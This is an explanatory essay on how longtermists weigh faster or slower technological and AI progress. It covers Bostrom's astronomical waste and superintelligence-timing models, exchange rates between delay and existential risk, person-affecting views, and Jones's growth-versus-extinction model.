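# Faster or slower? How longtermists with the same values reach opposite conclusions about the pace of technology

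## What longtermists agree on, and why speed divides them

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important features of what people do now. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017. In *‘Longtermism’* (2019), he says he likes the name partly because it fits any factual view about how best to improve the long run. A longtermist might work on preventing human extinction, or might think, as the economist Tyler Cowen does, that faster economic and technological progress is one of the best ways to help. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) lists Cowen among longtermism's recent proponents alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is best known in this debate for arguing that safety should come before speed.

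Longtermists are most sharply divided over artificial intelligence (AI), though very little of their disagreement is about values. Some want to slow AI because it might destroy humanity. Others want to speed up technology, including AI, because they expect a richer and more advanced world to be safer.

### The shared premises

Longtermists on both sides usually start from impartial concern, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, no matter who they are or when they live. On this view, a child born in the year 5000 matters as much as one born this year.

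It follows that a benefit is not worth less merely because it comes later. Economists have good reasons to value a dollar next year less than a dollar now. A dollar now can earn interest in the meantime, and if people are richer later, each extra dollar will do less for them. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, accepts those reasons but notes that they apply to money, not welfare. He rejects pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because of its date. Even at a rate of 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one 21,000th of a life today, and the far future would affect almost no decisions. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, call a zero rate "near-essential" to their case. Almost all moral philosophers accept a zero rate. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill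 cite, 38 percent of academic specialists in discounting agreed with it.

Longtermists also usually assume that value adds up, both across lives and over time. Ord draws humanity's future as a curve whose height $v(t)$ is the value humanity achieves at time $t$. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve,

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt = \bar{v}\,\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is how long humanity lasts and $\bar{v}$ is the average height. Other things equal, a future that lasts a thousand times as long is a thousand times better. Not every moral theory allows this. Someone who judges the world by the average welfare of all the people who will ever live cannot date each bit of value and add up the pieces. But quite a few theories do allow it, and the simplest is total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare.

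The last premise is that the best choice under uncertainty is the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a health ministry can pay for only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100 people. The second has a 2 percent chance of saving 10,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected value is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 lives, so a ministry that goes by expected value chooses the second programme, despite the 98 percent chance that it will save nobody.

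Together, these premises imply that small changes in humanity's chance of survival are very valuable. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of people still to come is $10^{24}$. Their most cautious figure, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, is $10^{14}$, or a hundred trillion. Even on that figure, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. They estimate that $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives, while $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, even on the cautious figure. Spending $100 on further searches for large asteroids saves only 0.00003 lives on the cautious figure, less than bednets, but far more than bednets on the main estimate.

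The AI number deserves some suspicion. It depends on the assumptions that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 percent and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for estimates of this kind. They also adopt some of their premises for convenience, and think their case would still hold if one replaced total utilitarianism with various other theories or added some aversion to risk.

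Two people can accept all of these premises and still disagree about whether faster technological progress makes the world safer, because that is a separate question of fact.

### Catastrophe, hazard and speed

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. Greaves and MacAskill give an example that doesn't involve extinction, in which a dictator uses advanced AI to take over the world, crush all opposition and fix one ideology in place for as long as civilisation lasts.

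Writers define existential catastrophe differently, and the difference can matter. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, defines it as the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic cut in its potential. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define it as human extinction or an equally complete loss of human welfare. An asteroid strike that wiped out humanity would meet both definitions. If AI systems killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation of their own, that would meet the second definition but might not meet the first, since the AI systems might count as Earth-originating intelligent life.

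The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per year, given survival so far. Adding it up over all future time gives cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who count only catastrophes of human making, write the chance of lasting survival as

$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the hazard rate at time $t$ and the integral is cumulative risk. Cumulative risk is a sum of yearly rates and can be larger than 1, so it is not itself a probability. The higher it is, the lower the chance of lasting survival.

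If the hazard rate, the annual risk of catastrophe, stays at 0.1 percent, civilisation has about a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century but only about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving the next ten thousand years. Cumulative risk grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If the rate instead starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, cumulative risk levels off at 0.2, and the chance of lasting survival is about 82 percent. Today's hazard rate is the same in both cases, so longtermists can conclude little from it without some view of how it will change.

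Acceleration means making a technology, or all progress, arrive earlier than it otherwise would, and delay means making it arrive later. Both are relative to a default path that people often leave unstated. Someone who opposes a pause in AI development but is content with the present pace is resisting a delay, which is a weaker position than wanting AI to arrive sooner.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence, as Greaves and MacAskill define it, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The border between the two is vague. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) declines to define either term precisely because, he says, the argument about timing does not depend on exactly where the line falls.

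### Three questions that debates run together

"Should we go faster?" can mean at least three things.

One version of the question is whether all progress should go faster. Toby Ord takes this up in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He considers a burst of activity that puts science, technology, the economy, institutions and moral norms all one year ahead of where they would have been, and finds that its value depends heavily on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. We can't learn this from the historical record of rising living standards. Ord does not conclude that progress is bad, and adds that these doubts about advancing it don't undermine the case against stagnation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a middle course, in which a society does nothing to slow science but puts its extra effort into goals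 other than speeding it up.

The question can also be about a single technology, and the answer may then differ from the answer for progress as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result in favour of acceleration applies only when everything that affects the hazard rate moves forward together. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. A longtermist can therefore consistently support economic growth and slower AI. AI is somewhat hard to separate from overall progress, though, because a system that could do research would speed up many other fields too.

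The question can also be whether a particular policy would help. Even if it would be better for AGI to arrive five years later than it otherwise will, a particular moratorium might fail to achieve that delay, or achieve it in a harmful way. Bostrom (2026) warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes two ways a slowdown could backfire. Computing power could keep accumulating during the slowdown, creating a hardware overhang, and AI capability could then jump when developers use it. Risk from different dangerous technologies could also keep building up during the delay.

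*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models international agreements to restrain AI, shows why the details of a pause matter. The model includes two kinds of risk. Transition risk comes from taking a particular step, such as deploying a new technology, and here the steps are rapid jumps in AI capability. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, which here means running AI systems at a given level of capability. A pause stops the transition risk, but the state risk continues at the frozen level and falls only as safety research advances. The baseline calibration also puts three quarters of the total hazard in the last three months of a full-speed run-up, so the amount of danger a pause interrupts depends heavily on its timing. A modeller chose these figures as inputs, and nobody has measured them. The model's structure is still useful because it shows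 that different pauses can leave different amounts of risk.

### The main positions

Bostrom's 2003 paper is the classic argument for putting safety before speed. Bostrom grants that delay wastes an enormous amount of resources that could support good lives. But any delay people could realistically cause is tiny compared with the billions of years at stake, so he gives priority to lowering the risk of existential catastrophe.

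Trammell and Aschenbrenner also care about long-term survival, but give nearly the opposite advice. They see growth as the way out of danger, because a world that already has dangerous technology does not become safe by stagnating, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the revised version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". This theoretical result shows how growth could lower total risk, but not whether the real world meets the required conditions.

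Other longtermists care less about the overall pace than about the order in which technologies arrive. They want protective technologies to come before dangerous ones, a strategy called differential technological development. Ord describes a broader version, differential progress, which includes moral and institutional progress and might involve delaying some science and technology. People who disagree about growth can agree on this approach, but they may still disagree about which technologies are protective.

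In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026), Barnett argues for faster AI mainly because of its benefits to people alive today, such as better medicine and greater prosperity. Barnett thinks that nobody can reliably predict effects over billions of years, and doubts that delaying AI would do much to reduce the risk. A commenter on the essay fairly pointed out that "accelerationist", taken literally, implies that AI is now moving too slowly, and asked how fast it should go.

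Two of these positions, safety before speed and growth as the way out, rest on longtermist premises. The imaginary planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model may discount the future, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge the results by the chance of long-term survival. Differential technological development can rest on longtermist premises too, although someone who cared only about this century might want vaccines before bioweapons just as much. Barnett's main argument does not need these premises, though part of the essay disputes, on longtermist terms, that an AI takeover would deprive the universe of its future. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology and markets to advance as fast as possible, mostly does not argue from longtermist premises.

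Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers seem to reach opposite conclusions because they answer different questions. The 2026 paper finds that launching superintelligence fairly soon is often worth even a high risk of catastrophe, but it deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. It leaves the analysis that includes possible future generations for another time.

### The order of the assessment

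The following questions can help determine whether longtermism favours haste or delay in a given case. Their order matters because the answer to an early question can change what the later ones are about. For instance, someone who counts only existing people will consider waiting far worse.

1. How much value does a year of delay cost, compared with a small change in the probability of existential catastrophe?
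2. Does the loss of possible future people count as a loss, or do only the people who exist or will exist anyway matter?
3. If AI systems replaced humanity and carried on civilisation, how much of the future's value would be gone?
4. Does faster progress across the board raise or lower cumulative risk?
5. When one particular step is dangerous, how long is it worth waiting for that step to become safer, given the other risks that people run in the meantime?
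6. Which technologies should come sooner and which later, and can anyone actually change their order?
7. Could haste, or delay, make a bad state of affairs permanent?
8. How much should caution about bad outcomes, or deep uncertainty about the probabilities, change the answer?
9. What does the calculation recommend with all these answers in it, and which of them would have to change to reverse the result?

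## Putting a price on a year of delay

On the impersonal view, it is a loss when possible future lives are never lived, whoever would have lived them. Delaying technology causes such a loss, because stars are burning now with nobody there to use their energy, and a civilisation that reaches them later will find less of it left. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom first estimates how many lives a delay would lose, then compares that loss with the harm of extra risk.

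### How many lives a second costs

Bostrom starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about $10^{13}$ stars. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could use the resources of each star to run a computer performing $10^{42}$ operations per second. Simulating one human mind takes perhaps $10^{17}$ operations per second, so the number of minds that could run at once is

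$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}.$$

If each life lasts a century, a century of delay means $10^{38}$ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly $3 \times 10^{28}$ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to $10^{29}$.

Not everyone thinks a simulated mind would be a person, so Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans only. If 10 billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean over ten trillion ($10^{13}$) fewer lives. He sets aside a much higher published estimate because it assumes a civilisation could put everything now going to waste to productive use, and no known technology comes close.

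This looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add, even on the cautious figure, more than a thousand times as many lives as there are people alive today. Bostrom grants that few other philanthropic causes could match this, provided that the extra lives are worth living. Some people think that faster development is the best way to improve the long-term future. *Speeding up development*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, mentions astronomical waste as an argument they could use.

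### The exchange rate between delay and risk

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion because a second of delay loses one second's worth of lives, while an existential catastrophe loses all later lives as well. He says cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't derive this figure, but a simple model produces it.

Suppose that humanity survives with probability $p$, and that if it does, its future lasts $L$ years at a steady value of $v$ per year. Suppose also that something outside human control, such as the stars burning out, fixes the end date. The expected value of the future is then $pvL$. A delay of $D$ years removes $D$ of the good years, which is a fraction $D/L$ of the total. If the delay also raises the chance of survival by $\Delta p$, it is worthwhile when

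$$(p + \Delta p)\,v\,(L - D) > pvL, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad \Delta p > p\,\frac{D}{L}.$$

Since $p$ cannot be more than 1, a delay of $D$ is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than about $D/L$. With $L$ at a billion years and $\Delta p$ at 0.01, a delay of up to 10 million years is worthwhile. If survival is less than certain, an even longer delay is acceptable, because a delay wastes resources only in futures where somebody is around to use them.

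The number of lives at stake cancels out of the formula. At $10^{29}$ lives a second, a billion-year future holds about $3 \times 10^{45}$ lives. One percent of that is $3 \times 10^{43}$, the same number that would be lost through 10 million years of delay. If we count only biological humans, all these numbers of lives are $10^{16}$ times smaller, but the answer is still 10 million years. So a reader who finds $10^{29}$ absurd needs some other reason to reject the exchange rate.

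In Bostrom's paper, the stakes are astronomical for both delay and extinction. Safety takes priority because one percent of a billion-year future is ten million times as much as one year of it. People who retell the argument sometimes miss the scale of the loss from delay. Barnett, for instance, presents it as a comparison between the billions of lives that faster technology might save and the $10^{23}$ or more that extinction would prevent.

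### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

A billion years is only a round number for $L$. Another approach is to work out what share of the universe's resources goes out of reach each year. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so every year more galaxies become too distant for even light leaving Earth to ever reach them.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region we can still reach or influence the affectable universe. On the standard cosmological model it is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and the radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

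$$\frac{3}{16.5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}.$$

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, out of some 20 billion. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) and Ord both put the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8. Redshift is the stretching of light from distant galaxies, which astronomers use to estimate how far away they are.

At this rate it would take 50 million years to lose 1 percent of the volume. The share lost with each year of delay is therefore about a fifth of that in Bostrom's example, even though Ord considers a far larger region, with at least a hundred million times as many stars. The annual loss and the total both grow with the region, so their ratio does not grow. The ratio also hardly depends on how fast spacecraft can go, as long as they reach at least 2 percent of the speed of light. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) admits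 that the loss of entire galaxies might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste", but he thinks that only the relative loss, which is slow, matters.

Paul Christiano (2013) had earlier used the universe's age to make a rougher estimate of one part in 10 billion a year. According to the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, the reasoning is that the universe has existed for around 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if its usable value were now decaying much faster than that rate. Ord's figure is about twice as high, which is close agreement for such different methods.

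The starlight now going to waste counts for little in either figure. Ord suggests that this waste may not matter much, because stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that learned to use black holes this way would have lost little of its potential energy supply to wasted starlight.

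Greaves and MacAskill mention several possible lifespans for humanity, which give further values for $L$. The table treats survival as otherwise nearly certain.

| Basis of the estimate | Share lost per year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, 200,000 more years | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 years |
| Earth stays habitable for 1 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
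| The affectable universe shrinks (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| The universe's age limits its rate of decay (Christiano) | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years |
| Stars keep forming for 1 trillion years | 1 in 1 trillion | 10 billion years |

The last row understates the loss from delay for a civilisation that wants to spread between galaxies, because it includes only lost time. Ord calculates that a delay of 10 billion years would also put about 80 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

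On the middle three rows, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by more than a threshold between one in ten billion and one in a billion. Even on the first row, the threshold is only 0.0005 of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate existential risk that precisely, so anyone who expects a delay to change the risk noticeably, in either direction, can ignore the lost resources. The EA Forum's entry likewise compares a decade of delay, which loses perhaps a billionth of the attainable value, with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, which loses a thousandth, or a million times as much.

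### Assumptions that could change the rate

If time preference discounts value by 1 percent a year, the future counts as though it lasted only about 100 years, and a one-year delay forfeits about 1 percent of its total value. Reducing risk by one percentage point is then worth roughly one year of delay, rather than 10 million. Bostrom says his argument can accommodate some discounting. That is plausible for his claim that the waste is enormous, but the exchange rate between risk and delay is much more sensitive to the discount rate.

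*Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (2024) defends pure time preference, arguing that moral concern for future well-being should decline over time, partly for reasons of equality and special duties. Someone who accepts this argument has to recalculate the exchange rate with whatever discount rate it supports.

The model also treats value as constant over time. If value instead grew by 2 percent a year until a fixed end date, a one-year delay would lose about 2 percent of the total, because it would cut off the last and most valuable year. But that growth couldn't continue for long. In 10,000 years it would multiply value by about $10^{86}$, and the affectable universe has at most about $10^{23}$ stars, so each star would have to support $10^{63}$ times as much value as the whole world does today. A more realistic pattern might be a civilisation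 that spreads in all directions at constant speed, so that its value grows with the cube of time. A year of delay would then lose $4/L$ of the total instead of $1/L$, which is a small difference.

Assuming a fixed end date may overstate the loss from delay. If humanity eventually destroys itself through something it does at a certain stage of development, delaying all progress by a year would also postpone the end by a year, and no good years would be lost. Ord found the same uncertainty when he asked whether advancing all progress would be valuable.

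Cosmologists could also be wrong about dark energy, the unknown energy that drives the accelerating expansion. Ord notes that on some alternative models the universe tears apart after a finite time, which would leave us much less time to wait. On others there is no finite limit to the number of galaxies we could reach, and delay would probably lose us less.

### Why the arithmetic does not favour delay

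Bostrom sums up his advice to utilitarians in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" His calculation shows only that risk outweighs timing. It includes a term for the effect of delay on the chance of survival, $\Delta p$, but does not establish whether that term is positive or negative. The maxim is therefore not necessarily advice to slow down, though it can sound that way, especially since Bostrom contrasts maximising the pace of technology with maximising its safety.

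Two people can accept all of Bostrom's calculation and still give opposite advice about delaying a technology by five years. Suppose both put existential risk at 10 percent without the delay. One thinks the delay would lower the risk to 9 percent, because researchers would have time to find safeguards. The other thinks it would raise the risk to 11 percent, because less careful developers would catch up. The first expects the delay to add about 1.1 percent to the expected value of the future, and the second expects it to subtract about as much. Both should also subtract the value of the five lost years, which is half a millionth of one percent if the future lasts a billion years.

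Waiting can itself be dangerous. If the world faces a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, and the technology would end that hazard, then a year's delay loses about a thousandth of the future. That is around five million times the loss from Ord's receding galaxies. For a longtermist who wants to go faster, the danger of waiting is therefore a stronger argument than the loss of galaxies.

The maxim is also too narrow, because catastrophes are not the only events with lasting effects. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had already treated existential risk reduction as one kind of "trajectory change". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would make the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. Relative to a safe and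 free future, the expected value is 99 percent without the government and 95 percent with it, so minimising risk gives the worse result. The example does not support haste, since a permanent 5 percent loss also far outweighs a year's delay. But it does show that a delay should be judged by its lasting effects on how good the future is, as well as on whether there is one. Ord makes the same point when he says that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved what civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

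All of this assumes the impersonal view. Bostrom argues that speed matters much more to people who care only about those who already exist. Some philosophers also distrust any argument that multiplies a huge stake by a tiny probability, although the exchange rate depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many lives it contains.

The phrase "astronomical waste" has added to the confusion. Bostrom's subtitle makes clear that he meant the opportunity cost of delayed technological development, but other writers soon applied the phrase to the losses from extinction. The EA Forum's entry quotes Carl Shulman using it in 2012 for the loss if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal calling extinction an "astronomical waste" in 2019. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for this second meaning. Waste in Bostrom's sense is a very weak reason to hurry, while waste in the later sense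 is a reason to do whatever makes extinction less likely. A reader who meets the phrase in an argument about pace should therefore check which loss the writer means.

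## Checking whose lives are being counted

The trade-off between delay and risk depends on counting people who may never be born. If they are left out, a year of delay is no longer trivial. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and a technology that arrives a year late comes too late for those who die in that year.

Bostrom recognised this in the last part of his 2003 paper, where he asked what follows from a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then bad because it cuts those people's lives short, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. If people alive today have a real chance of living to benefit from advanced technology, speed matters as well as safety, because some of them will die during any delay.

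This makes disagreements about pace hard to interpret. If one person wants to launch superintelligence soon and another wants to wait twenty years, they may disagree about how dangerous it is, or they may agree about the danger and disagree about whether unborn generations count. More evidence about AI could settle only the first kind of disagreement.

### What a person-affecting view leaves out

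In the forum discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, one critic imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. The critic expected almost any politician to call this extremely bad. On a strict person-affecting view, it is bad only to the extent that it makes living people's lives worse, for instance because they wanted children.

The view need not be selfish. Another participant pointed out that some very committed altruists hold it, and that creating new happy people while existing people suffer is not obviously altruistic. A common argument for the view is that someone who never exists misses out on nothing.

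Working out who "will exist anyway" is often difficult. The arrival date of superintelligence would affect whom people meet and when they have children, so within a few generations, different dates would lead to almost entirely different people being born. Bostrom avoids this difficulty by counting only people alive now.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

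$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true whenever $x$ is below about 97 percent.

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption about what medicine could achieve, not a forecast. Bostrom considers it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and describes the estimate as theoretical.

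More generally, let $m_0$ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and $m_1$ the yearly risk after a successful one. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching immediately is better for existing people than never launching if

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The length of life matters much more. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold drops to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

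Bostrom compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The comparison works for one patient's prospects, but a patient who dies in surgery can still leave descendants, while extinction rules out all future descendants. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) draws the same distinction in economic terms. Unless people are purely selfish, they can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but they cannot hedge against extinction that way.

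Bostrom's model leaves this out completely, as a footnote in his paper shows. He says the probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill, so a 20 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of one person in five. For a longtermist these are very different, because humanity could lose a fifth of its members and still have a long future.

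### How long existing people should wait

Most people who want to slow AI are not proposing to give it up forever. They hope that safety research will make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom models this by letting the risk fall over time from its starting value $p_0$:

$$P(t) = p_0\,e^{-rt},$$

where $r$ is the rate of safety progress. If $g$ is the fraction of the remaining risk that research removes each year, then $r = -\ln(1-g)$. A launch at time $t$ gives existing people an expected

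$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

years of life. The first term is the life they can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately if this is negative.

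To see how the formula works, suppose the risk is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of people die, but half of them would not have survived the launch anyway, so only about 1.25 percent die because of the wait, and waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 10 percent, another year removes only 1 point of risk and about 2.25 percent die because of the wait, so it is better to launch.

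The waiting times below are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his formula.

| Risk removed per year | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 58 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
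| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon finishes the safety work, while with slow progress people die during the wait and the risk falls little. Intermediate rates can favour a long wait, mostly when the starting risk is high.

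The choice of values matters most when research reduces the risk slowly. If launching has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and research removes 1 percent of that risk each year, existing people gain by launching today. A longtermist who accepted the same numbers would see a strong reason to wait, because cutting existential risk by even half a percentage point matters far more than avoiding a year's delay.

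### Discounting, better lives and extra years

The basic model treats all years of life as equally valuable. Bostrom relaxes this in three steps, each added to the one before.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
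| Life after launch also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra life also has diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years makes people more willing to delay the launch, because most of the 1,400 years they could gain are far away, while the risk of dying in the launch is near. If life after the launch would be good enough, discounting has the opposite effect, because people want that much better life to begin sooner.

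Better quality has a limited effect, however. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best only if the risk were below

$$\frac{m_0+\rho}{m_0+\rho+r},$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the limit is about 34 percent. Above it, people who want the prize very badly should still wait, because waiting improves their chance of getting it.

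The last row allows for the possibility that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects centuries. Bostrom uses the utility function

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $x$ is now the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life and $\gamma$ sets how quickly extra life loses value. He takes $\gamma = 0.26$ from research in health economics. Ignoring discounting, a life 35 times as long is then about 14 times as good. Someone with this function would refuse a coin flip between instant death and twice as many remaining years, as most people would. But 14 times as good is still a huge prize, so the curve moves the launch date without changing the general picture. In the case where a 50 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch still carries a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone.

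A stronger version of the same thought is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond seventy adds little. On this view, waiting would look much better, especially for the young, who could lose a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks old age seems less worth prolonging mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that old people value staying alive, but weak evidence about the value of living for many centuries.

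Even if only existing people count, their interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on these assumptions they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. The best launch date therefore depends on whose interests get the most weight, and giving extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians do, tends to make it earlier.

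### Moving fast to AGI, then pausing

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between its arrival and its full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away by default. Until it arrives, research removes 5 percent of the risk a year. The rate rises to 70 percent a year for about the first four months after AGI, then falls to 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The five years before AGI remove less than a quarter of the risk, while the first 1.3 years after it remove nearly half of what remains.

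Bostrom sums up the general pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach AGI quickly and then pause. If the starting risk is 50 percent and nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people can change the arrival date, the best plan is to skip the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years. If the starting risk is 80 percent, there is no reason to speed up, and the best pause is 2.2 years.

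This advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, and the assumed rates of progress are illustrative. If research on weaker systems were almost as useful, there would be much less reason to hurry towards AGI. The advice also requires that somebody be able to pause once AGI arrives without the pause backfiring. Bostrom says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

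Basing the launch decision on safety tests can work better than any fixed launch date. In Bostrom's version, developers do not know the starting risk, and an unsafe system is more likely to fail each test. They launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent, though in some other scenarios it shortens the pause. The benefit depends on decision-makers being willing to act on bad results.

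A medical breakthrough without superintelligence could matter more than any of this. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because existing people would face no more risk of death during that time than they now face in ten years. He models a large fall in mortality but does not estimate how likely one is, which is a serious gap because the case for haste depends on superintelligence being the only realistic way for people alive today to avoid dying of old age.

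### Jones's choice between growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones starts with income instead of lifespan. As Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Jones's simplest version, AI raises consumption by $g = 10$ percent a year, and the hazard rate is $\delta = 1$ percent. The planner should stop when

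$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar does less for them. The right side is 10, so it is worth running the AI for a while.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is worth the same, the planner runs it for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and there is a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, with a curvature of 2 instead of 1, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a total risk of about 4 percent. If the hazard rate is 2 percent, the right side falls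 to 5, and the planner should never start.

Bostrom notes that in Jones's model the tolerable risk is much greater if AI reduces mortality as well as raising consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption soon loses most of its value to them, but an extra year of life does not. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people wealthier should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to stop ageing.

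The stopping condition contains no term for how long humanity lasts, so giving more weight to future generations would not change the answer, provided that stopping AI fixes consumption at its current level forever. That empirical assumption is doubtful. If later generations could become just as rich by safer means, running the AI now would only make people rich some years sooner, while extinction would still mean losing everything.

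### What critics say, and what Bostrom replies

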